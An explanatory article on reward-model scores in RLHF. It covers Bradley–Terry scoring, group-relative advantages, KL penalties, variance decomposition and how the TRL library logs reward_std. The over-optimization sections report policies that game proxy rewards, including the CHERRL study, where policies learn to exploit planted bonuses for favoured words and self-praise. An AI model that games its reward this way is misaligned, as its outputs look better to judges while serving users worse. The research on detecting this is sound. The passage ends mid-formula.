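# Reward-model scores and their variance within sampled groups in reinforcement learning from human feedback

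## How responses are sampled, scored and compared in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using human judgements about its answers. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

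*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers written by people. They then train a second model, the reward model, on human comparisons between answers to give any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this procedure, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

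Researchers call the language model trained in the last stage the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and training shifts that distribution. The average score of the responses is the easiest to monitor during training, but the shift comes from differences between scores, so it depends a good deal on how far apart they are.

### From preferences to scores

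An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns many such choices into scores. It assigns each response a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers the first response is its strength divided by the sum of the two. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

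which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into a single number. For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

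The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score on another therefore leaves the preference probabilities and the loss unchanged, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another does not establish that the policy answered the first prompt better. Score levels are unlikely to be random, because a single network produces all the scores, but the comparisons do not tie the level on one prompt to the level on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

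The gap between two scores on one prompt has a clearer meaning, because the formula converts it into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This interpretation still depends on assumptions. If annotators prefer a first response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites this failure with cyclic preferences as a reason to look for a more general model.

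For problems with a checkable answer, such as arithmetic or code with tests, developers often replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to any other. These rewards mean the same thing on every prompt, whereas reward-model scores vary continuously on a scale with no fixed zero.

### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (2026) divides a training step into six stages. Its example uses a checker, but the stages are the same with a reward model.

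1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes G complete responses to each prompt. It samples every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. Together they form the group for that prompt, and the program records the probability of each token for later use.
3. The reward model gives each finished response one score.
4. The program compares the scores within each group and converts each into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update will favour or disfavour that response. In the simplest version the advantage is the score minus the mean score of the group.
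5. The program runs the policy over the responses again and computes a loss from the advantages and the token probabilities.
6. An optimizer changes the policy's parameters slightly, and the changed policy generates the responses for the next batch.

The core of the update is a short formula. Lambert writes the change in the parameters as proportional to

advantage × ∇ log π(response | prompt),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response and the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the policy along that direction and makes the response more likely. A negative one moves it the opposite way, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing. Most methods that compare responses within a group give every token of a response the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in an otherwise good answer gets the same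 push as the rest of it.

A training step can use many responses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a study of training with verifiable rewards and human demonstrations, sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts per step, and discarded all 1,024 after one update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common form of the group comparison, sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question. A learned reward model scored them, although the data for that model came from checking answers against a rule.

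Comparing responses within a group saves memory and suits the way the reward model is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out that the older pipeline has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value model, which learns to predict the score a response is likely to get. *DeepSeekMath* removed the value model by using the group's average score in place of its prediction. It also notes that a group-relative advantage fits the reward model's training data, which are comparisons between responses to the same question. If the scores on a prompt are all 10 too high, the group mean is also 10 too high, and subtracting it removes the error.

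### The KL penalty

Left to itself, the loop would chase the score wherever it led, including into strange text on which the reward model's judgement is worthless (the problem of over-optimization). Most RLHF training therefore adds a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The algorithm maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this case it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of log π − log π_ref. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce.

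Wang and colleagues derive the gradient of this objective. In that gradient, the penalty changes each score r to r − β(log π − log π_ref). If β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and the policy has become 148 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, that response's score falls by about 0.2, because the logarithm of 148 is about 5. A deduction of that size has little effect when the responses' scores differ by whole points, but it could reverse their order when the scores differ by hundredths.

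Implementations differ in where they put the penalty. Some subtract it from the score before the comparison, so the group's mean and spread include it. *DeepSeekMath* instead adds it to the loss as a separate term to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantages, so the comparison uses the plain scores. Lambert reports that a KL penalty remains the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, but that many people who adapted RLHF code to checker rewards switched it off. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, sets β to zero by default, and its documentation cites several studies that found the term inessential. *Right in the Right Way* trained without the penalty on bug fixing and on a number puzzle with code, but kept a small one (β = 0.001) for story writing because its Llama models did not train stably without it.

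### Means, spreads and three kinds of variance

This example uses two prompts, A and B, with four responses each. The scores are invented but plausible for a real run.

| Prompt | Scores | Group mean | Within-group standard deviation | Within-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.25 |
| B | 5.02, 5.01, 4.99, 4.98 | 5.00 | 0.0158 | 0.00025 |

The group mean m is the sum of the scores in one group divided by G. The within-group standard deviation, written σ, measures how far the scores typically lie from that mean:

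σ = √( [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_G − m)²] / G ).

Dividing by G gives the population standard deviation. For A, the four deviations from the mean are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Their squares average 1.25, and the square root of that is 1.118. The average reward is the mean over all the responses in a batch. If the batch contained only A and B, it would be 2.75, which is not representative of either group.

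The square of σ is the within-group variance. It estimates, from G responses, the variance of the score over all the responses the policy might give to the prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this underlying variance for one prompt, one policy and one reward model. The paper also rewrites it as half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, which is perhaps easier to picture. A low value means the reward model hardly separates the responses the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model can therefore show a high variance with one policy and a low one with another.

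Between-prompt variance is the variance of the group means. With means of 0.5 and 5.00, it is 5.06, four times the variance within A and about 20,000 times the variance within B. It may reflect how hard the prompts are for the policy or only the arbitrary level of the scores, but subtracting the group mean removes it from the advantages in either case. People can easily mistake it for within-group variance because training software sometimes reports a mixture of the two. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, logs reward_std as a standard deviation over the full batch, so it would be large here even if the scores in both groups were as tightly packed as B's.

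In textbooks on reinforcement learning, "variance" usually means the variance of the gradient estimate, which is how much the computed update would change if one repeated the step with the same policy and prompts but newly sampled responses. Razin and colleagues add a footnote to warn readers that this is different from the variance of reward scores. Lambert attributes the variance of the gradient estimate to small samples, because the program estimates the effect of a change in the policy from only a handful of responses, and a different handful would give a different estimate.

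Prompt B shows that the gradient estimate can be very noisy even when the scores are almost identical. If the update used B's raw scores as advantages, every sampled response would get a push of about 5 towards higher probability. Because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average over all possible responses. Over four responses they do not cancel, and the remainder is large and depends mostly on which four were sampled. Subtracting 5 from each score shrinks the pushes to 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 and removes most of the noise, while the within-group variance stays at 0.00025. Lambert gives the general rule that subtracting a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce its variance. Sampling more responses also makes the estimate less noisy, but it does not change the spread of scores that the policy and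 the reward model together produce.

### Which prompt should count for more?

The policy should apparently learn more from prompt A than from prompt B. A's best and worst responses differ by 3 points, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a judge would prefer the best one 95 percent of the time. B's best and worst responses differ by 0.04 points, which gives a probability of 51 percent, close to chance. An update proportional to the score differences would depend almost entirely on A.

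But the order of B's responses may be correct. If all four are good answers, small improvements may be the only ones left to make, and a policy that never acts on small differences will never make them. An update that used only the ranking of the responses would treat the two prompts alike. B's high mean doesn't settle whether its small differences matter, because score levels are hardly comparable across prompts. The eight scores alone can't show whether B's differences of hundredths of a point reflect quality or error in the reward model.

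## What the average reward shows about a policy

The average reward is usually the first curve people look at in a training run. A rise shows that the policy is improving only if the prompts and the reward model stay the same and higher scores still correspond to better responses. Keeping the prompts and reward model fixed is easy, but higher scores often stop corresponding to better responses partway through training.

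### The zero and the unit are arbitrary

A single score has no absolute meaning, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. Adding any number c(x) to every score on prompt x gives new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), which fit any set of pairwise comparisons exactly as well as r does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that r and r′ also lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. That policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) multiplies every weight on the prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1.

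Adding 10 to the four scores on prompt A from the earlier example raises the average reward over A and B from 2.75 to 7.75, but training with centred scores would not change.

The unit is a convention too. A lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance of being preferred only because the Bradley–Terry formula sets the scale of its logistic curve to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this assumption explicit when it derives the formula from a more general model. With a scale s, the probability would be 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/s)), and doubling both s and all the scores would leave it unchanged. Even with s fixed at 1, two reward models can differ in how widely they spread their scores, because one may be more confident than its accuracy justifies. Before comparing reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022)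 shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, then rescaled them to fit known preference probabilities.

### Which averages can be compared

The average reward on a set of prompts is the sum of w(x)m(x), where w(x) is the share of prompt x in the set and m(x) is the policy's mean score on it. If two policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, the difference between their averages is the sum of w(x)[m₂(x) − m₁(x)], so any offset c(x) shared by all scores on prompt x cancels. A gain of 0.3 over the starting policy on a fixed set of prompts is therefore meaningful, even though neither average is meaningful on its own.

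If the prompts change, the offsets no longer cancel. With equal numbers of prompts like A and like B, the average is 2.75. With 40 percent like A and 60 percent like B, it rises to 3.20 even though the policy has not changed. A curriculum that adds harder prompts during training can keep the average flat while the policy improves, and a filter that drops hard prompts can raise it. Switching to a new version of the reward model mid-run can also make the average jump.

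Most runs also draw different prompts at every step, which adds noise. If the between-prompt variance is 5.06, as in the example, and each step uses 128 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives the batch average a standard deviation of √(5.06/128), or about 0.2. An improvement of 0.05 from one step to the next would be too small to distinguish from this noise.

With an automatic checker, an average reward of 0.4 means that 40 percent of the responses were correct, but the average also changes when the mix of prompts changes.

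### Do score levels carry information anyway?

The training loss does not determine c(x), but the offsets of real reward models are fairly regular. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and scored them with three reward models. They then predicted each prompt's mean score from the prompt alone, using a linear function of its embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its text). With one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation across held-out prompts, depending on the language model. Within single categories such as coding or mathematics, they explained 19 to 50 percent.

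The levels are more predictable than arbitrary offsets would be, but they may still not reflect quality. A reward model that scored all poems above all computer code would also have predictable levels, regardless of how good the poems or code were. If anything, the result makes changes in the prompt mix more worrying, because extra coding prompts would move the average in a consistent direction instead of adding noise that evens out.

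Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the levels track quality. They pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores and looked up human annotators' helpfulness ratings for those responses. The main pool had four responses to each of 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, rated from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the prompt's mean, estimated from twelve other responses to that prompt. This doesn't change the order of responses within any prompt, so any change in the quality of the selection must come from the levels.

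Subtracting each prompt's mean score led to worse selected responses for all six of the main reward models. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The subtraction lowered this average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the reward model with the largest loss, it replaced half of the selected responses, which had averaged 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. That model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The subtraction also lowered the pass rate for all six models on a set of instructions with automatic checks, and lowered quality for five of the six on news summaries.

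The levels therefore reflect quality to some extent, but also a good deal that is unrelated to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts, and found it much larger for models than for human annotators. On HelpSteer the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and AI judges, and 0.26 for the human ratings. On the later HelpSteer2 dataset it was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six main models and about zero for the human ratings.

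Reward models can learn each prompt's mean rating more accurately if the training loss penalizes errors in it. In one comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models directly on the ratings, with or without such a penalty. The version without it ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1 percent against 75.3), but the responses it selected from the pool were 0.12 points less helpful. A benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt would therefore have given a higher score to the model that was worse at selecting from the pool.

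All of this concerns choosing data from a pool. A preliminary test found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with the subtraction and without it, and training that centres scores within groups discards each group's average score anyway. A low average on an unfamiliar set of prompts is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't measure how bad they are.

### Over-optimization

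The average reward can rise while the responses get worse, even with a frozen reward model and fixed prompts. Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

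They optimized in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose with the proxy score, then peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

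R is the gain over the initial policy. The constant α describes the early rise and β the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero by a divergence of 55. The reinforcement-learning formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data up to n = 60,000.

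Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policy sizes. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping the run earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

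Why does the gold score fall instead of levelling off? Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But this fraction is always positive, so simple noise slows the gold score down and can never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after more length has stopped helping.

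The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### When the proxy and the ground truth part

Recent work has looked for what determines the turning point. One factor is the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of quality, however good the proxy is. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second ceiling that grows only with √(log M). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

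√(min{log M, K}).

Once the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, K, exceeds log M, where M is the amount of preference data, moving further away adds risk and no benefit. Ten times as much preference data would raise this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a linear function of M explained 57 percent. Because log M explained 99.0 percent, the experiment supports very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The experiment used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, without training a policy.

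The effect of a proxy's mistakes also depends on which responses it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reverse the order of the best responses with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. Errors among the best responses did little harm at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew, because optimization concentrates on those responses. A proxy can make such errors and still have high accuracy over all pairs.

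Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. (Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the variance of the scores.) The paper's judges were language models that picked the better of two stories, some after writing out their reasoning and others at once. The reasoning judges agreed with a gold judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the quick judges reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end, losing 130 rating points against 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge had different training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning judge avoids that problem. The earlier version, with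 79.2 percent accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3 percent.

Over-optimization also appears in current group-based training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions. A cheap AI judge rewarded each response by checking it against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the same judge and a stronger one from another company graded responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Scoring each group on a random subset of the criteria reduced the decline.

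In such runs nobody knows exactly when the trouble started, because the true quality is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with CHERRL, an environment in which they plant the flaw themselves. An AI judge gives a clean score, and the training reward adds 0.5 whenever the response has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy came to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words and step 478 for self-praise, so a number of steps that is safe for one feature may not be safe for another. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in poor ones, so rewarding quality also increased their use. Self-praise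 was more common in poor responses, so the reward for quality suppressed it for a while.

Changing the training objective can raise the peak gold score. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) added a bonus to GRPO-style training to hedge against errors in the reward model. The gold score on held-out prompts peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO.

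### Making the average informative

The easiest improvement is to score the starting policy and every later checkpoint on a fixed set of held-out prompts, using the same reward model, and plot the difference. This removes the effects of offsets and prompt mix, and it exposes gains that exist only on the training prompts. It does not detect over-optimization. In the medical run, the score that climbed to 72 percent came from held-out questions, and the policy's habits raised the training judge's scores there as well.

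A second reward model that is not used in training can detect when the policy is exploiting the first model's errors. The two models score on different scales, so a comparison should use the directions of their reward curves rather than their heights. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too harsh by the same amount lowers its whole curve, but cannot make it fall while the other rises. The check is weaker if the second judge's errors change as the policy changes, or if both models miss the same flaws. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94 percent of the outputs at the policy's peak began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. When a different judge compared policies from two of their settings, those trained with quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

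Human ratings and task results are slower and more expensive, so developers can save them for a few checkpoints, especially around the point where a second reward model's scores start to fall. The test has to measure the skill that training was meant to improve. Using CHERRL, Wang and colleagues trained one model on health questions with a bonus for self-praise, and it scored 36.1 on a health benchmark. A model trained the same way without the bonus scored 47.4, and the untrained model scored 42.8. Scores for some of the other models that exploited their reward hardly dropped on a general chat benchmark, possibly because that benchmark's AI judge rewards the same habits.

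Plotting reward against KL divergence instead of training steps allows a fairer comparison between runs with different learning rates, since it shows how much reward each run gained at the same distance from the initial policy. This comparison works only within one optimization method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n before it improves or over-optimizes to the same degree.

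The average reward can also mislead when the KL divergence is small, if the reward model occasionally gives extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting KL divergence can then fail to limit the proxy reward. It proposes a limit based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. If the initial policy writes an odd response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 500 points above everything else, then raising its probability to 1 percent adds only 0.08 units of KL divergence but lifts the average reward by 5 points. The other 99 percent of responses stay as they were. The median score would barely move, so plotting it next to the average is useful.

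## Measuring the spread of scores within and between prompts

The standard deviation of scores over a whole batch combines the spread among responses to the same prompt with the spread between prompts. Only the spread within prompts drives the update. The law of total variance separates the two exactly.

### Splitting the batch variance

Let M be the average over the batch and m the mean of one group. Each score's deviation from M then has two parts:

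r − M = (r − m) + (m − M).

The best response to prompt A scored 2 in a batch with an average of 2.75, so its deviation of −0.75 is 1.5 − 2.25. Squaring both sides and averaging over the batch gives the average squares of the two parts plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because the deviations within each group sum to zero. With groups of equal size,

total variance = mean within-group variance + between-prompt variance.

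For A and B, the mean within-group variance is (1.25 + 0.00025)/2, or 0.625, and the between-prompt variance is 5.06, for a total of 5.69. So 89 percent of the batch variance comes from the gap between the two prompts, which can't be used to tell which response to either prompt is better. Almost all of the other 11 percent comes from A.

Those percentages depend on the arbitrary level of the scores on each prompt. Adding 4.5 to every score on prompt A would raise its mean to 5.00, the same as B's. The between-prompt variance would then fall to zero, and the within-prompt share would rise from 11 to 100 percent.

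Standard deviations don't add up in this way. The average of σ over A and B is 0.567, but the square root of the mean variance is 0.791. The square root of the mean variance is larger whenever σ differs between groups. Suppose two groups both have σ = 1, and later one has σ = 1.41 and the other has σ = 0. The mean within-group variance stays at 1, but the average standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71. A falling average standard deviation can therefore mean that the spread has become concentrated in fewer prompts.

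### Estimating σ from a few responses

The group mean is computed from the sampled scores themselves, so those scores lie closer to it than to the policy's true mean for the prompt. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by G therefore gives, on average, only (G − 1)/G of the true variance. Dividing by G − 1 instead removes this bias. For A, it raises the variance from 1.25 to 1.67 and σ from 1.118 to 1.291.

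The choice of divisor has little effect on the update if every group has the same size, because it changes every σ by the same factor. It matters more when comparing runs with different group sizes.

Random error is a larger problem. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(G − 1)).

| Group size G | Average variance with divisor G, as a share of the true variance | Relative error of the standard deviation |
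|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 4 | 75% | 41% |
| 8 | 88% | 27% |
| 16 | 94% | 18% |
| 64 | 98% | 9% |

With eight responses per prompt (G = 8), the estimate of σ, the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, falls between about half and one and a half times the true value 95 percent of the time. Two prompts with the same true σ will give estimates that differ by a factor of two or more in about 9 percent of cases. Occasional extreme scores make the estimate less accurate. Its standard error is about 27 percent of σ if the scores are normally distributed, but about 41 percent if their distribution has an excess kurtosis of 3 (a measure of how heavy the tails are, zero for a normal distribution).

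Averaging the standard deviation over a batch removes most of the random error. With 128 groups of eight and the same true σ in each, the average has a relative error of about 2.4 percent. A small bias remains even with the G − 1 divisor, because the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is too low on average. For normally distributed scores, it is 8 percent too low at G = 4 and 3.5 percent too low at G = 8. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from four to eight therefore slightly raises the average measured spread, even if the policy and the reward model are unchanged.

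Sampling error also inflates the between-prompt variance. A group mean has its own sampling variance of σ²/G, so on average

observed variance of group means = true between-prompt variance + mean σ²/G.

Even if all prompts had the same true mean, between-prompt variance would appear to be an eighth of the total variance with groups of eight, and half with groups of two. *p1* (2026), a study of how to choose system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question), makes the same split for the variance between system prompts. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, randomness in the responses accounted for most of the variance. The differences between system prompts were larger on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench.

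Subtracting the estimated noise corrects the between-prompt variance but can make the estimate negative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, estimated a between-prompt share of −0.01 for the human ratings on HelpSteer2.

Another remedy is to combine each group's estimate with information from other groups. For right-or-wrong rewards, *EBPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with

(1 − S) × group mean + S × global success rate,

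where S is a number between 0 and 1. If one of eight responses is correct, the global rate is 0.5 and S is 0.2, the result is 0.2 instead of 0.125. Pooling estimates of σ in a similar way would make them steadier too, but it would also blur real differences between prompts.

### What training libraries log

The meaning of reward_std in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has changed between versions. In March 2025, the *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within reward groups. By version 0.22.1, the documented definition depended on scale_rewards, the setting that controls how the trainer rescales centred scores. With "group" or "none", reward_std was still the average over groups, but with "batch" it was the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. The documentation from the time of version 1.6.0, in mid-2026, defines it over the full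 batch whatever the setting.

Consistent with this, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* from that period logs the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. The function that computes it divides by n − 1 by default, both for the batch and for single groups. With that divisor, the two definitions give very different numbers for A and B.

| Quantity | A and B as given | With 4.5 added to A's scores |
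|---|---|---|
| Mean within-group variance (divisor G) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Between-prompt variance | 5.06 | 0 |
| reward_std as an average over groups | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| reward_std over the full batch | 2.55 | 0.85 |

Someone comparing runs on the old and new versions could mistake this fourfold difference for a change in the policy. Within a single run on the new version, reward_std can fall because the prompts' average scores have moved closer together, even if the scores within each prompt vary as much as before.

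TRL's other measure, frac_reward_zero_std, is meant to give the fraction of responses in silent groups, where all scores are equal and every advantage is therefore zero. The code tests whether a group's standard deviation is within about 10⁻⁸ of zero. This works well for a checker that gives only 0 or 1. But a reward model rarely gives different responses exactly the same score, so the measure can stay near zero even when the scores in most groups are as close together as those in B.

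The logged fraction of groups with zero standard deviation is also uninformative under two settings. If scale_rewards is "batch", Hugging Face's code checks whether the standard deviation of the whole batch is zero. Every response shares that number, so the logged fraction can only be 0 or 1, and it will normally be 0 even if nine groups in ten have identical scores within the group. The same happens with an option that normalizes several rewards separately before adding them.

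The library verl-omni, which trains image generators with similar methods, uses clearer definitions. Its *Training Metrics* (2026) defines std_mean as the sum of the groups' standard deviations divided by the number of prompts, and zero_std_ratio as the fraction of groups with a standard deviation of exactly zero. The definition of std_mean doesn't specify whether the standard deviations use the divisor G or G − 1. For A and B, std_mean is 0.57 with G and 0.65 with G − 1, so comparing values with another library requires checking the code.

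None of these measures is the mean within-group variance from the decomposition, but TRL also records each response's prompt and rewards, so a user can group the rewards by prompt and calculate it.

### Putting reward models on the same scale

Multiplying every score by a positive constant c multiplies the standard deviation σ by c and the variance by c². A reward model that spreads its scores twice as widely as another therefore has four times the variance, even if the two models rank every pair of responses the same way. One has to choose a common unit for the scores before comparing their variances.

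Razin and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts from the initial policy. For each reward model, they subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores from every score and divided by the standard deviation. This gives each model a total variance of about 1 on the initial policy's responses, so the average within-prompt variance they report is roughly the fraction of total variance that occurs within prompts.

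The drawback is that the unit now depends on the prompt offsets. A and B together have a standard deviation of 2.385 (with divisor n), and dividing by it reduces A's σ from 1.118 to 0.47. Adding 4.5 to A's scores first makes the rescaled σ 1.41. Training on centred scores would treat the two cases identically without the rescaling, but with it, score differences are three times as large in the second case.

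Dividing by the square root of the average within-prompt variance avoids this problem, because the offsets don't affect that variance. But it also sets the average within-prompt variance to 1 for every reward model, so the average can no longer be used to compare models. The scaled scores still show how each model's variance is distributed over prompts and how it changes during training.

Razin and colleagues repeated one experiment with this second method. The variances from the first method still predicted how fast the proxy reward rose, with a correlation of 0.94 in both cases. All the reward models now started with the same average within-prompt variance, so the first method seems to measure something besides the overall size of the score differences.

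A third option is to rescale each model's scores until the Bradley–Terry formula matches known preference probabilities, as Gao and colleagues did. The gap between two scores then corresponds to the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. Two scores drawn from a normal distribution with σ = 1 differ by 1.13 on average, which gives a probability of 76 percent. For B's σ of 0.0158, the average gap gives 50.4 percent. This seems the best unit for deciding whether a spread is large enough to matter, but it requires preference data on responses like the policy's own.

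All three methods change only the unit of the scores. A nonlinear change, such as replacing scores with ranks, also changes the shares of variance within and between prompts. Whatever the unit, a fair comparison uses the same prompts, policy, sampling settings and group size.

### How much of the variance lies within prompts?

With the first method, Razin and colleagues measured within-prompt variances of 0.31 to 0.63 for five reward models on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, or roughly 31 to 63 percent of the total variance. The reward model with the highest within-prompt variance was trained only on comparisons between the policy's own responses, and the one with the lowest was trained only on responses from an existing dataset. Perhaps a reward model learns to separate the policy's responses better when it has seen similar ones in training. For ArmoRM, the public reward model that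 served as ground truth, the within-prompt share was about 26 percent with this policy and 24 and 32 percent with two smaller ones, so the share depends on both the reward model and the policy.

The shares are lower for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, compared two ways of turning pass-or-fail verdicts from an AI judge into a score. The usual way adds up the points for the criteria that a response meets. Their alternative, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows a method for scoring exams. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality z passes with probability

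Φ(a(z − b)),

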